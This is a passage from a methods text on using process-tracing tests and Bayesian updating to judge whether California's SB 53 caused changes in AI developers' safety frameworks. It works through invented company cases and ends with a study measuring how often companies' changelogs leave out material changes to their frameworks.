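The same claim must also pass a hoop test. If any step was enough by itself to produce the section, SB 53 must have been necessary for that step. Suppose the board had ordered the section in December 2024, with a budget and a date, and that this was enough to produce it. Nobody had introduced the bill by then, so SB 53 wasn't necessary for the order or the section.

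SB 53 was not sufficient to produce the section if the section also depended on something the act couldn't have caused. For example, Larkfield's quarterly assessments might depend on monitoring software that its security team had already built after a theft. In that case, the act may still have been necessary.

These arguments are easier to make about steps that are close together. An investigator can say with some confidence why a board voted as it did on the day it read its lawyers' advice, but would find it much harder to say directly why a framework published in December resembles a bill from January.

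### How a strong test becomes a weak one

Each test combines a fact about the case with a generalisation about how such cases go. For example, the generalisation "Only someone who had read SB 53 would use this phrase" makes the phrase a smoking gun, and "A company that changes its policy to obey a law asks its lawyers first" makes legal advice a hoop. Mahoney points out that if there is good reason to doubt the generalisation, either test becomes a straw in the wind, because the fact still holds but no longer proves or eliminates anything. Collier makes the same point about Straker's knife, which is a smoking gun if nobody would carry such a knife innocently and a straw in the wind if carrying it would merely be odd.

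Van Evera describes two disputes among historians about the strength of such tests. In December 1912 Kaiser Wilhelm II held a bellicose meeting with his military leaders, which some historians took as a smoking gun for a German plot to start a major war. Critics replied that the Kaiser often said things he didn't mean when he was angry. If his temper explains the meeting equally well, the meeting isn't unique to the plot theory. Other historians blame the Spanish-American War on American leaders who conspired to seize the Philippines. Critics object that no diary, letter or archive mentions a conspiracy. Defenders of the theory answer that good conspirators leave no records, so a conspiracy wouldn't be certain to produce such evidence.

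Both arguments will recur with AI companies. An executive who tells a conference that "regulation made us do this" may be explaining a decision or lobbying against the next bill. When no compliance memo turns up, someone will say that lawyers keep such advice confidential. That is usually true, but the reply is dangerous because an explanation that predicts no visible evidence can't fail a test. An investigator who accepts this reply should also accept that the missing memo doesn't support the explanation.

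Several straw-in-the-wind tests together can provide stronger evidence than one alone. Mahoney notes that a false hypothesis may pass one weak test by luck but is unlikely to pass many. The tests have to be independent, so three news articles based on the same press release count as one test.

A test can also be too hard, and Van Evera warns about conditions in which another force works against the cause. If Larkfield was racing a competitor to release a model in December 2025, SB 53 might have pushed it to test longer while the race pushed it to test less, and the published testing time might show no change. Failing the test wouldn't prove that the act had no effect. If testing time had risen despite the race, that would be unusually good evidence of an effect.

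### What remains of the doubly decisive test

According to the table, passing a doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. In 2014 the political scientist Ingo Rohlfing objected that this confuses two properties of evidence. Evidence is unique to an explanation when no rival predicts it, but it contradicts a rival only when that rival predicts the opposite.

For example, only the legal explanation would lead us to expect an October email in which Larkfield's chief lawyer orders the internal-use section because of SB 53. But that email doesn't contradict the theory that an insurer demanded the section too.

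Rohlfing examined ten ways in which two explanations can share or differ in their causes, mechanisms and outcomes, and found that confirming one refutes the other in only four. In trade talks, for example, the theory that governments want to gain more than their partners contradicts the theory that they are content with any gain. But landowners in imperial Germany could have rigged elections both by taking over the local administration and by bullying the people who depended on them, so proof of one method is not evidence against the other.

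A doubly decisive test, whose prediction is both certain and unique, can still confirm or eliminate the explanation being tested. It eliminates rival explanations only if they are mutually exclusive, which Zaks considers rare, or are worded to exclude each other, like the four for Larkfield's three-month commitment. Mahoney is similarly cautious, for a different reason. One document may bear on several explanations, but the investigator has to test each one separately, using whatever generalisation applies to it. The entry "substantially weakened" in the smoking-gun row needs the same care, since a smoking gun for the act may not weaken the insurer explanation at all.

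Rohlfing also separates predictions that are unique in principle from cases in which only one explanation could be at work, and advises considering this difference when choosing cases. A company that has signed the EU Code might keep a changelog because of the Code or because of California's SB 53. The Code is a less likely reason for a company that declined to sign, so that company is a better case for studying SB 53's influence. The signatory may be the more useful case for studying the effects of both.

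### Tests for a law's effect on a company

Van Evera's *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory* gives four questions to ask of any explanation of a single event. The first is whether the general claim behind it is true. If roosters' crowing doesn't cause sunrises, it didn't cause today's sunrise. For a company, the general claim might be that disclosure laws alter what firms write. The second question is whether the cause was present, such as whether the provision was in the bill by the relevant date. The third is whether the necessary conditions held, such as the company being large enough for the law to cover it. The fourth is whether the steps between cause and effect appear when and where they should. If an asteroid killed the dinosaurs by setting forests alight, there should be soot in sediment of the right age around the world.

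The tests below apply these questions to a claim that a particular provision caused a particular change. The type given for each test assumes that the investigator has no special reason to doubt the generalisation behind it.

| What to look for | Type | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The change came after the company could have known of the provision | Hoop, usually very easy | Publication may come months after the decision, and a company that lobbied on the bill may have known before the public did |
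| The law covered the company, or the company expected it to | Hoop | A company outside the law may copy one inside it |
| No finished draft of the change predates the bill | Hoop; an early draft is a smoking gun for an existing plan | Outsiders rarely see drafts, and an early one may respond to an older bill such as SB 1047 |
| The text uses terms found only in the statute | Smoking gun for content | Legislators may have borrowed the terms from companies, or lawyers may have added them to a finished text |
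| The change covers only what the law covers | Smoking gun if the legal boundary is arbitrary, otherwise a straw | The company may have its own reason to stop there |
| An internal memo orders the change for compliance | Smoking gun | A manager may cite the law to win support for an existing plan |
| The practice stops where the law does not apply | Smoking gun for practice | The risk may stop at the same place |
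| The company abandons the work when legislators drop the provision | Smoking gun for anticipation | Money or staff may have run out at the same time |
| The company had refused to make the change before | Straw in the wind | It may have objected to a legal duty and not to the practice |
| The company made other preparations for the same law | Straw in the wind | They show that it took the law seriously, not that the law caused this change |

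"The company complied with the law" isn't on the list, because a company that only relabels its existing practice complies too.

Before using the wording test, a researcher has to check that the phrase doesn't appear in any other document the drafters might have read, including older frameworks, voluntary pledges and bills in other states. Later laws can also repeat the statute's wording, so a framework drafted after May 2026 could have taken California's phrases from the Illinois act.

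A legal boundary helps show a law's effect when developers would have no other reason to draw it. Suppose Larkfield has two models of nearly equal ability, one slightly above SB 53's computing threshold and one slightly below, and assesses internal use only for the one above. The models are about equally risky, so the act probably explains the difference, provided no earlier rule used the same threshold. If Larkfield assesses both, that is only weak evidence against the act's influence, since one procedure for every model may be simpler to run than two.

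The test about dropped provisions suits SB 53 because legislators removed so much from it, including the audit requirement. If a company started looking for an auditor in the summer of 2025 and called off the search after the amendment, that would be good evidence that it had been preparing for the bill. Keeping an auditor would be harder to interpret, because the company may have wanted an audit all along or may have already signed the contract.

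The last row of the table resembles what Collier, following Mahoney, calls an auxiliary outcome, which is something the cause would also have produced outside the main chain of events. Straker lamed some sheep while practising the operation he planned for the horse. Their injuries make Holmes's account of his intentions more believable, although they played no part in his death. Larkfield's equivalent might be a job advertisement for someone to prepare its summaries for California's Office of Emergency Services.

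Relabelling an existing practice would pass the first five tests as easily as a real change. If Larkfield's engineers had been checking internal use since before the bill and the company's lawyers then wrote up the checks in statutory language, the document would have the right date, terms and scope. Only the tests of what staff did or why they did it can distinguish relabelling from real change, and those are the hardest for outsiders to run.

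### When the claim changes from timing to content

The December date is a hoop test for the claim that SB 53 made Larkfield publish version 3 by the start of January. A company working to a legal deadline will almost certainly try to meet it, so publication in March would have badly damaged the claim. The December date doesn't confirm the claim, because a company may want to finish a revision before the holidays for its own reasons.

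If the claim is instead that SB 53 supplied the section's wording, the same date is straw-in-the-wind evidence, because it fits the claim only slightly better than it fits rival claims. Larkfield could have missed the deadline and still copied the statute in March, or met the deadline with wording that didn't come from the statute.

Statutory wording is stronger evidence about a revision's content than about its timing. Suppose version 3 uses a phrase that first appeared in SB 53. The phrase is a smoking gun for the claim about content, but only a straw in the wind for the claim about timing, since lawyers might have added it to a revision that was due in December anyway. An investigator may then treat the whole legal explanation as proven, including the parts that the phrase doesn't support.

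### The dropped promise

SB 53 could also have led Larkfield to drop its promise to halt training, by making the published framework enforceable. A company that can be fined for breaking its own commitments has a reason to make fewer of them. The main rival explanation is that Larkfield wanted to be free to keep training while its competitors did.

Larkfield removed the promise after it knew that the act would bind it to its framework, so the explanation passes the first hoop test. That test is easy to pass, given how often Zhu found companies weakening or removing commitments. If Larkfield had also cut its other firm promises and kept the vague ones, that would be a straw in the wind, because competition and legal risk both give a company reason to drop firm promises.

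A better test is whether Larkfield kept the promise anywhere else. If it was worried about enforcement, it might have moved the promise to a voluntary policy outside the framework that the act requires it to follow, whereas if it was worried about competition, it would have wanted to drop the promise altogether. Finding the promise intact in a separate policy would be close to smoking-gun evidence that the act caused the change. Not finding it would be only weak evidence against that explanation, because SB 53 also penalises false statements about catastrophic risk, and cautious lawyers might have wanted the promise removed from every document.

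## Combining evidence with probabilities

The labels "hoop" and "smoking gun" indicate which result of a test would matter more. They don't show how to combine several tests, or what to conclude when an explanation passes one and fails another. Bayes' rule helps with both problems by specifying how much an investigator's confidence in an explanation should change with new evidence.

Take two competing explanations, L (the law caused the change) and R (something else did), and a piece of evidence E. In its odds form, the rule is:

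P(L given E) / P(R given E) = (P(L) / P(R)) × (P(E given L) / P(E given R))

The fraction P(L) / P(R) is the prior odds, or how many times as probable as R the investigator thought L was before seeing the evidence. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if L is true divided by its probability if R is true. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds. Someone who starts with even odds and finds evidence three times as probable under L as under R ends with odds of 3 to 1, which gives L a probability of 3 / (1 + 3), or 0.75.

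Each test has one likelihood ratio for passing and another for failing. Suppose a trace would turn up with probability 0.95 if the law caused the change and 0.60 if it didn't. The ratio for finding it is 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6. The ratio for not finding it is 0.05 / 0.40, or one-eighth. A test with ratios like these is a hoop test. The table shows the probability of an explanation after each kind of test, starting from 0.5.

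| Test | Chance of passing if the explanation is true | Chance of passing if it is false | Probability after passing | Probability after failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Passing a hoop test raises confidence only slightly more than passing a straw-in-the-wind test. Passing the smoking-gun test raises it to 0.94 because the evidence is fifteen times as probable if the explanation is true as if it is false, even though a true explanation would produce that evidence less than a third of the time.

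The probabilities in the straw, hoop and doubly decisive rows come from the political scientists Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs, whose graphs Andrew Bennett reprints in an appendix to Bennett and Checkel's *Process Tracing* (2015). In a 2019 addendum, Collier credits Humphreys and Jacobs's 2015 article with turning the two yes-or-no questions behind the four tests into continuous scales. Humphreys and Jacobs's later book, *Integrated Inferences* (2023), describes a method in which the researcher draws a causal model of the case and then derives the probabilities from it.

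Bennett's own example is Nina Tannenwald's study of why no country has used nuclear weapons since 1945. Tannenwald's explanation is a taboo, and Bennett gives it an illustrative prior probability of 0.40. If the taboo mattered, officials should at least have raised moral objections in their meetings (probability 0.90), but they might have done so even if the objections had no effect on decisions (0.70). Tannenwald found such objections, which raises the probability of the taboo explanation only to 0.46. Officials who favoured using the weapons might also have complained that the norm constrained them. Such complaints were risky to make, so they are unlikely even if the taboo mattered (0.20), but they are much less likely if it didn't (0.05). Tannenwald found such complaints too, and they alone raise the probability from 0.40 to 0.73. If the two findings are independent, together they raise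 it to 0.77.

Evidence can be consistent with an explanation and still count against it. In another of Bennett's examples, a detective thinks a trained killer and a jealous lover are equally likely to have committed a murder. The killer has ten weapons, including a gun, while the lover has only a gun and a knife. A gunshot wound is consistent with the killer's guilt, but it lowers the probability from one in two to one in six, because the lover was five times as likely to use a gun. Similarly, a new section on manipulation in December 2025 would fit SB 53's dates but count against SB 53 as the explanation, because the EU Code is the more likely source.

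### A case with three explanations

Tidewell is another invented company that SB 53 covers. On 18 December 2025, it publishes a section committing it to pay outside assessors to test each new model, and the assessors start work soon afterwards. The investigator has three possible explanations for why Tidewell began this testing. SB 53 may have led to it. Tidewell may have been keeping up with competitors that already used assessors. Or its safety team may have decided on the testing before the bill existed, in which case the testing would have gone ahead without the law.

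The investigator assigns a prior probability of 0.4 to the hypothesis that Tidewell was responding to SB 53, and 0.3 each to the hypotheses that it was following a competitor's example or an internal plan. Tidewell published just before the act took effect. That timing has a probability of 0.6 if the company was responding to the act but only 0.1 under each of the other hypotheses, since either of those could have led to publication in any month. The section also uses the statute's wording, which has a probability of 0.7 if Tidewell was responding to the act, 0.1 if it was following a competitor, and 0.2 if it was following its own plan, because a safety team is somewhat likely to have read the bill.

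With more than two explanations, the simplest method is to multiply each explanation's prior by its two probabilities, then divide each product by the sum of the three products.

| | SB 53 | Competition | Earlier plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Publication just before the act took effect | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Statutory wording | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.168 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
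| Final probability | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The timing alone raises the investigator's confidence that SB 53 was the cause from 0.4 to 0.8, and adding the wording raises it to 0.95. This doesn't mean that SB 53 accounts for 95 per cent of Tidewell's testing. *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a short guide from the development research institute IIED, warns that the method can explain how a cause produced an effect but can't estimate an intervention's net effect.

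### When the plan includes relabelling

The explanation that Tidewell was following an earlier plan fit the evidence poorly because the investigator assumed a safety team would publish on its own schedule and in its own words. But Tidewell's lawyers might have reworded the plan in the statute's terms in time for the deadline.

Suppose the investigator widens the plan explanation to include this possibility. Publication just before the act took effect now has a probability of 0.5 under the plan, and statutory wording has 0.6. With everything else unchanged, the probability of the SB 53 explanation falls from 0.95 to 0.64, and that of the plan explanation rises from 0.03 to 0.34. The investigator has no new evidence, but with a more realistic rival explanation, the two clues together are 1.4 times as probable under SB 53 as under the plan, down from 21 times in the first calculation.

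A commitment's timing and wording are better evidence for the origin of its form than for the origin of its content, because the act's deadline and terms shape the document no matter when the engineers started the work.

The priors may need changing too. A wider explanation covers more ways the change could have happened, so it should usually have a higher prior. If the investigator raises the prior for the plan to 0.5 and lowers the priors for SB 53 to 0.3 and competition to 0.2, the posterior probability is 0.45 for SB 53 and 0.54 for the plan.

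### Evidence that is not independent

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. If Tidewell's next system card repeats the statutory phrase because somebody pasted it from the framework, the second appearance adds no new evidence. An investigator who counted it anyway would raise the probability of the SB 53 explanation from 0.95 to 0.99 in the first calculation.

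Timing and wording are also linked under the wider plan explanation, because the same lawyers would have influenced both. Suppose that, if Tidewell had an earlier plan, there is a 0.8 chance that it relabelled the plan and a 0.2 chance that it published the plan unaltered. Suppose also that a relabelled plan is as likely to show each clue as a response to SB 53 (0.6 for timing and 0.7 for wording), while the original 0.1 and 0.2 apply to an unaltered plan. Averaging the two cases gives the 0.5 and 0.6 used above. But a relabelled plan is more likely to show each clue than an unaltered one, so the clues appear together more often than they would if they were independent. The probability of finding both under the plan explanation is therefore 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.34, rather than 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30. This lowers the probability of the SB 53 explanation from 0.64 to 0.62.

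That correction is small, but splitting the plan in two also shows that the two clues can't separate SB 53 from a relabelled plan. Before the evidence, SB 53 had a probability of 0.40 and a relabelled plan had 0.24, which is odds of 5 to 3, and the odds are the same afterwards. The clues do almost rule out competition and an unaltered plan. The probability that SB 53 shaped the document is now 0.98, while the probability that it led to the testing is 0.62.

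More clues of the same kind wouldn't help. Bennett illustrates this with a magician whose coin keeps landing heads. A long run rules out a fair coin fairly tossed, but it can't show whether the magician switched coins or practised the toss. A slow-motion video would be more useful than another ten tosses. For Tidewell, the equivalent of the video might be the date on its first contract with an assessor.

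### What a missing document is worth

Suppose a search would have a 0.4 probability of finding a contract older than the bill if Tidewell had an earlier plan, and a 0.02 probability under the other explanations. Finding one would lower the probability of the SB 53 explanation from 0.62 to 0.08, while finding none would raise it to 0.72.

These figures assume a thorough search. According to Bennett, the chance of finding a trace depends on three things: whether the process left one, whether the people who had it kept it and made it available, and how hard the researcher looked. For an investigator with access to Tidewell's contract files, the chances might be 0.8, 0.5 and 1, which multiply to 0.4. For an outsider who reads only public documents, they might be 0.8, 0.05 and 0.5, giving 0.02. If the outsider finds no contract, the probability of the SB 53 explanation stays at 0.62.

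Bennett uses the search for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq to show how much a lack of evidence can prove. Saddam Hussein had the motive and the means to hide such weapons, so the lack of evidence before the 2003 invasion was only a weak sign that he had none. It became a much stronger sign once the US Army had occupied the country and searched it for months. Bennett adds that people may create evidence for a false explanation. A company that wants credit for acting voluntarily can publish a blog post describing a long-standing plan, so the investigator has to estimate how likely the company would be to publish that post if it had had no such plan.

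### Starting points and ranges

Ideally, priors come from many earlier cases. With so few frontier developers, they will be partly guesswork, and two careful people may guess differently.

Strong evidence can make different priors unimportant. Bennett imagines two observers judging whether a coin has two heads. One starts with a probability of 0.01 and the other with 0.5. After ten heads, they are at 0.91 and 0.999, and more heads would bring them closer. Tidewell's evidence has this effect only if the investigator ignores relabelling. The table varies the prior for SB 53 and splits the remaining probability equally between the rival explanations.

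| Prior for SB 53 | Final probability, plan without relabelling | Final probability, plan with relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

In the middle column, even a sceptic concludes that SB 53 was probably the cause. In the last column, the sceptic and the enthusiast still disagree, and the investigator should report the disagreement.

The other inputs are uncertain too. If the chance that Tidewell relabelled an earlier plan is between 0.5 and 1, and the prior for SB 53 is between 0.3 and 0.5, the final probability for SB 53 is between 0.46 and 0.79. This range is more informative than a single figure of 0.62. The investigator should also say which input matters most. Here it is the prior, because changing it alone moves the result from 0.51 to 0.71, while changing the chance of relabelling alone moves it from 0.57 to 0.71. If the range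 includes 0.5, as it does here, the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

### The dispute over Bayesian methods

In 2015 Bennett knew of no full study that had used explicit priors and numerical updating in process tracing. Some methodologists thought the approach impractical and warned of false precision. Bennett replied that using numbers only makes public the assumptions researchers already have to make. A researcher who calls a clue "strong evidence" has implicitly judged how often it would appear if the explanation were false, and stating that judgement as a number lets others challenge it.

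Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, applied the method to Fairfield's published study of attempts to tax economic elites in unequal democracies. An appendix to that study had sorted the evidence into hoop tests and the like. They replaced those tests with explicit Bayesian analysis, in an exercise they called the first of its kind. They support the approach, but in an earlier version of the article, *Formal Bayesian process tracing*, they wrote that putting numbers on qualitative evidence involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness" and might prove unworkable beyond illustrative examples. They saw its main uses as training researchers' intuition and finding exactly where two scholars disagree.

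Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, examined four claims that supporters had made for the method:

- It allows causal inference from iterative research, in which the investigator moves back and forth between evidence and explanations.
- The order in which the investigator considers the evidence doesn't matter.
- It lets scholars engage fully with rival explanations.
- It prevents confirmation bias and explanations made up to fit the evidence.

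Zaks accepts that the method is a useful framework for iterative research but concludes that it currently introduces more bias than it corrects. Bennett and colleagues reply that Bayesian reasoning can strengthen qualitative research and that much of the dispute comes from different understandings of how it works. They propose rewording rival explanations so that only one can be true, as with Larkfield's four hypotheses.

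The claim about order holds for the basic rule, since multiplication gives the same result in any order. But Bennett concedes in an appendix that there is a difficulty when the investigator is unsure how to read the evidence. Suppose a former Tidewell employee says that lawyers started the testing programme. If a contract later shows the employee was wrong about the date, the investigator should trust the rest of the testimony less. Some methods that allow for this doubt give different results depending on which evidence came first, while others give the same result in any order but can't revise how far to trust a source. Bennett describes a possible solution by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow but notes that it was too new to have faced much scrutiny.

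Zaks also tried the method on an invented murder. A witness saw Adam's car near the scene, receipts placed Bertrand at a distant restaurant, and Bertrand had left a voicemail asking the victim to go to an office nearby. Zaks gave equal priors to three explanations: Adam acted alone, Bertrand acted alone, or Bertrand lured the victim to Adam. Zaks calculated a probability of 92 per cent for the third explanation, although no evidence linked the two men to each other or either of them to the killing.

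This result depends partly on assuming at the start that a conspiracy is no less likely than a lone killer. If the conspiracy has a prior of 0.05 and the rest is split equally, the same evidence raises its probability to 56 per cent. Anyone can check this because Zaks published the numbers. But Zaks's broader warning still applies, because a researcher absorbed in the calculation may not notice how thin the evidence is. The 0.95 for SB 53 looked just as impressive, but it depended on two facts about one document. Zaks also doubts that peer review will catch such mistakes, since reviewers of applied work usually know the subject better than the method.

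Zaks also objects that the probability of a piece of evidence often depends on something the explanation leaves open. Bertrand's receipts are weaker evidence if he planned ahead and gave somebody his card. Tidewell's plan raised the same problem, since its wording depended on whether lawyers had rewritten it. Splitting the explanation and weighting each part deals with the problem mathematically, but the investigator still has to choose the weights, and the 0.8 chance of relabelling was a guess.

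*Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis* has since used the method to re-examine two published studies of climate politics. Its findings largely supported the argument of the first, by Aklin and Mildenberger, but differed from the conclusions of the second, by Vormedal and colleagues. The method can therefore lead to a different conclusion from the original study's, but the disagreement doesn't show which conclusion is right.

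In research on a single AI company, probabilities are most useful as a check on the conclusion. If a plausible change to one probability reverses the conclusion, the investigator knows what evidence to look for next. The likelihood ratios deserve more attention than the final probability.

### Writing the tests down first

An investigator who expects SB 53 to have mattered may unintentionally decide, after reading Tidewell's framework, that its wording is strong evidence. One safeguard is preregistration, which means publishing a dated plan before collecting the evidence. The plan should state the exact claim, the rival explanations, the priors, the tests, the probability of each result under every explanation, and what finding nothing would mean.

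Preregistration works badly for documents that researchers have already read. An investigator who studied Tidewell's framework in January can't convincingly predict its contents in March, but can still preregister tests for evidence that hasn't appeared. California's first annual digest of safety incidents is due from 1 January 2027, and Illinois's first compliance audits will follow in 2028. A researcher who wants to know whether a law changes practice could write down now what each explanation predicts for the digest and the audits.

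Strict preregistration also conflicts with how most case research proceeds, since investigators often think of a good explanation only after seeing the evidence. Collier notes that Fairfield and Charman have used Bayesian reasoning to defend this practice. One compromise is to allow new explanations but mark them as new, record the date the investigator thought of them, and test them on fresh evidence where possible. In Tidewell's case, the relabelling explanation would be a late addition, and excluding it because nobody had preregistered it would have kept the probability of the SB 53 explanation at a misleading 0.95.

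### Independent raters

Another safeguard is to have other people estimate the probabilities. Each rater should work alone, without knowing the investigator's preferred explanation or the other raters' estimates. The investigator can also disguise the company's name and change the order of the explanations. The company is hard to disguise completely because anyone who follows AI policy may recognise a passage from a well-known framework. The best raters may be people who understand companies and their lawyers but don't know the particular case.

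The investigator should report the spread of the raters' results as well as the average. Suppose three raters consider only two explanations, SB 53 and the earlier plan. They accept prior odds of 4 to 3 in favour of SB 53 and agree that the timing has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, but they put the ratio for the wording at 1.2, 3.5 and 10. Their probabilities for SB 53 are then 0.66, 0.85 and 0.94. All three favour SB 53, but the first is much less certain than the third.

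Little is known about how closely raters agree on such judgements. Bennett cites a short example by the sociologist Peter Abell, who in 2009 asked a panel of trained researchers to estimate likelihood ratios from the same evidence, but Bennett gives no figure for their agreement. He suggests that scholars may agree most easily on which explanation a clue favours, even if they disagree on how strongly, and that experiments could test this. Evidence is mixed on how well people, including trained scholars, intuitively follow Bayesian logic. High agreement between coders on whether a framework's text changed wouldn't show that they agree on what caused the change.

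Raters can also agree because they share a mistake. If none of them considers that a developer could relabel an earlier plan as a response to the rule, they may all give the earlier plan a low probability as an explanation, and their close agreement will make the result look more reliable than it is. It helps to ask raters to suggest missing explanations before they estimate any probabilities.

### Publishing the evidence

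In *Reliability of Inference* (2020), Fairfield and Charman treat replication (applying the same methods to new data) as one part of reliability. Another researcher can check whether the same documents lead to the same conclusion about Tidewell, even though nobody can observe what it would have done that December without SB 53. This check requires the investigator to publish archived copies of the documents, the passages used, the searches that found nothing and the full table of probabilities.

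A reader who disagrees can then change one number and see how the result changes. Two people who dispute whether SB 53 caused Tidewell's testing might find that they agree on the timing, the wording and the priors, and disagree only about how often companies relabel existing plans, which they could investigate by looking at other companies. When a source is confidential, the investigator can publish the result with and without it, so that readers can see how much the result depends on evidence they can't check.

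## Building a dated record from public documents

The records of the invented companies Larkfield and Tidewell were tidy, but real developers overwrite files, withdraw old versions and leave changes out of their changelogs. An investigator therefore has to build the record before testing explanations against it. Building it takes seven steps.

1. List every version of the company's framework, starting with its own pages and then searching web archives.
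2. Save each file and compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. Record when the company wrote, approved and published the text, and when somebody captured the saved copy.
4. Match each commitment in one version with its successor in the next.
5. Decide which differences are material changes.
6. Attach the company's own account of the revision and mark which changes it identifies.
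7. Put the versions on one timeline with the laws and the events behind each rival explanation.

Zhu built most of such a record for the twelve companies with published frameworks and released the files, codes and scripts. The study measures how much a reader could learn about a revision from the company's own account of it, but does not examine why the company made the revision.

### Finding and saving every version

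Zhu looked for versions on each company's framework page, then in its announcement posts, then in the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. METR's list of the twelve companies is a good place to start, but Zhu never accepted a third party's list as the only evidence that a version existed. Zhu also never inferred that a version existed from a gap in the numbering. For example, the oldest Meta framework in the collection is version 1.1, which doesn't prove that Meta published a 1.0.

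The collection has 43 entries for frameworks and nine for companion documents, such as compliance frameworks. Fourteen of the files came from the Internet Archive, and Zhu couldn't retrieve three of the companion documents.

An investigator should also save the company's version history, because it changes. Anthropic (2026) gives the effective date of each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and links to marked-up comparisons for some of them. A copy of that page last updated on 26 May 2026 stops at version 3.3, so it lacks version 3.4, which followed on 8 July.

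If two researchers compute the same hash, they almost certainly have the same file, but a new hash doesn't show that anything important has changed. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* (2026), a tracker that covers 59 AI platforms, saves successive copies of policy pages. In September 2026 it logged a new version of the web page for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, with a new hash. The page had lost its title header and gained a loading indicator and a link to an article about research grants. ConductAtlas noted that the framework itself was the same, but a researcher who only counted hashes would have recorded a revision to a compliance document. It's safer to hash the document separately from the page around it.

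### Dating a document

Outsiders usually know when a company published a policy, but a causal claim often depends on when the company decided on it. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic then publishes the new text before it takes effect, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a commentary on that version. If a board approved a policy in August and the company published it in October, a governor signing a bill in September didn't prompt the policy, although the pending bill might have.

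Public documents sometimes show the delay between a policy's internal release and its publication. Anthropic gave its staff a revised policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 but didn't post it publicly until 24 March. An investigator who had only the public date could date the change more than a month late.

When a company gives no date for a change, the change happened between the last capture of the old text and the first capture of the new one. ConductAtlas captured the OpenAI page just after midnight on 7 September and again just after midnight on 9 September, so the page changed sometime in those two days. The record should give that range rather than a single day. Zhu's list dates Microsoft's February 2026 framework to 1 February, which may mean only that the month is known.

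### Matching commitments and coding the changes

Zhu defines a commitment as any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, whether the company says it "must" do something or only that it "may". Statements of current practice, such as "we test every model", count as firm commitments. A commitment's successor is the passage in the next version that covers the same subject, even if the company has reworded or moved it. A commitment with no predecessor counts as added, and one that remains only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations counts as relocated.

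Under the codebook, replacing "will" with "aim to" is a material change, but replacing "will" with "must" isn't, because "will" and "must" are both firm. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is also material, because the list defines what the commitment covers. An item introduced by "for example" only illustrates the commitment, so dropping it usually isn't material. A commitment that becomes stronger in one respect and weaker in another counts as weakened.

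Zhu then asked what a reader would have learned about each material change from the company's own account. The account could be a changelog, a version history, an announcement or a redline (a marked-up copy showing every edit). Comments employees make in a personal capacity don't count.

| Code | What a reader of the account would learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | That this commitment changed, and in which direction | Meta's changelog records that a "high" risk result now leads to deployment with mitigations, where it used to prevent release |
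| Partially announced | That this commitment or its type changed, but not how | Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, one of which had lost the example of AI progress doubling in speed |
| Silent | Nothing about this commitment or its type | OpenAI weakened a promise of access for outside researchers and governments to a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of its twelve changelog items mentions it |

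The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. Let M be the number of material changes, S the number of silent ones and P the number of partially announced ones.

Strict rate = (S + P) / M

Lenient rate = S / M

DeepMind's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, for example, contained 27 material changes. DeepMind announced 14, partially announced 10 by describing them only vaguely, and left out 3. The strict rate counts the partial announcements as unannounced, which gives 13/27, or 48 per cent. The lenient rate counts only the changes left out entirely, which gives 3/27, or 11 per cent.

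### How much the companies' accounts left out

Seven companies have published more than one labelled version, which gives nineteen pairs of successive versions. Zhu traced twelve of these pairs, covering 710 commitments.

| Revision | Company's account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share weakened, removed or relocated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
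| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
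| xAI 10 to 20 February 2025 | None | 1 | n/a | n/a | 100% |
| xAI February to August 2025 | None | 34 | n/a | n/a | 63% |
| xAI August to December 2025 | None | 9 | n/a | n/a | 25% |
| xAI December 2025 to June 2026 | None | 44 | n/a | n/a | 71% |

In the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, Zhu classed 252 of 392 material changes as silent on the strict reading (64 per cent, 95 per cent confidence interval 59 to 69) and 118 on the lenient one (30 per cent). Both figures depend on how finely Zhu divided the text, because one vague line in a changelog may cover several separate commitments. When Zhu counted changed sections instead, the rates fell to 49 and 20 per cent.

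Whether an account was narrative or itemised made little clear difference. Narrative accounts had a strict rate of 70 per cent and itemised ones 61 per cent, a gap that chance could easily produce with only eight revisions. Accounts with more separate items tended to leave out less, but this result is weak for the same reason.

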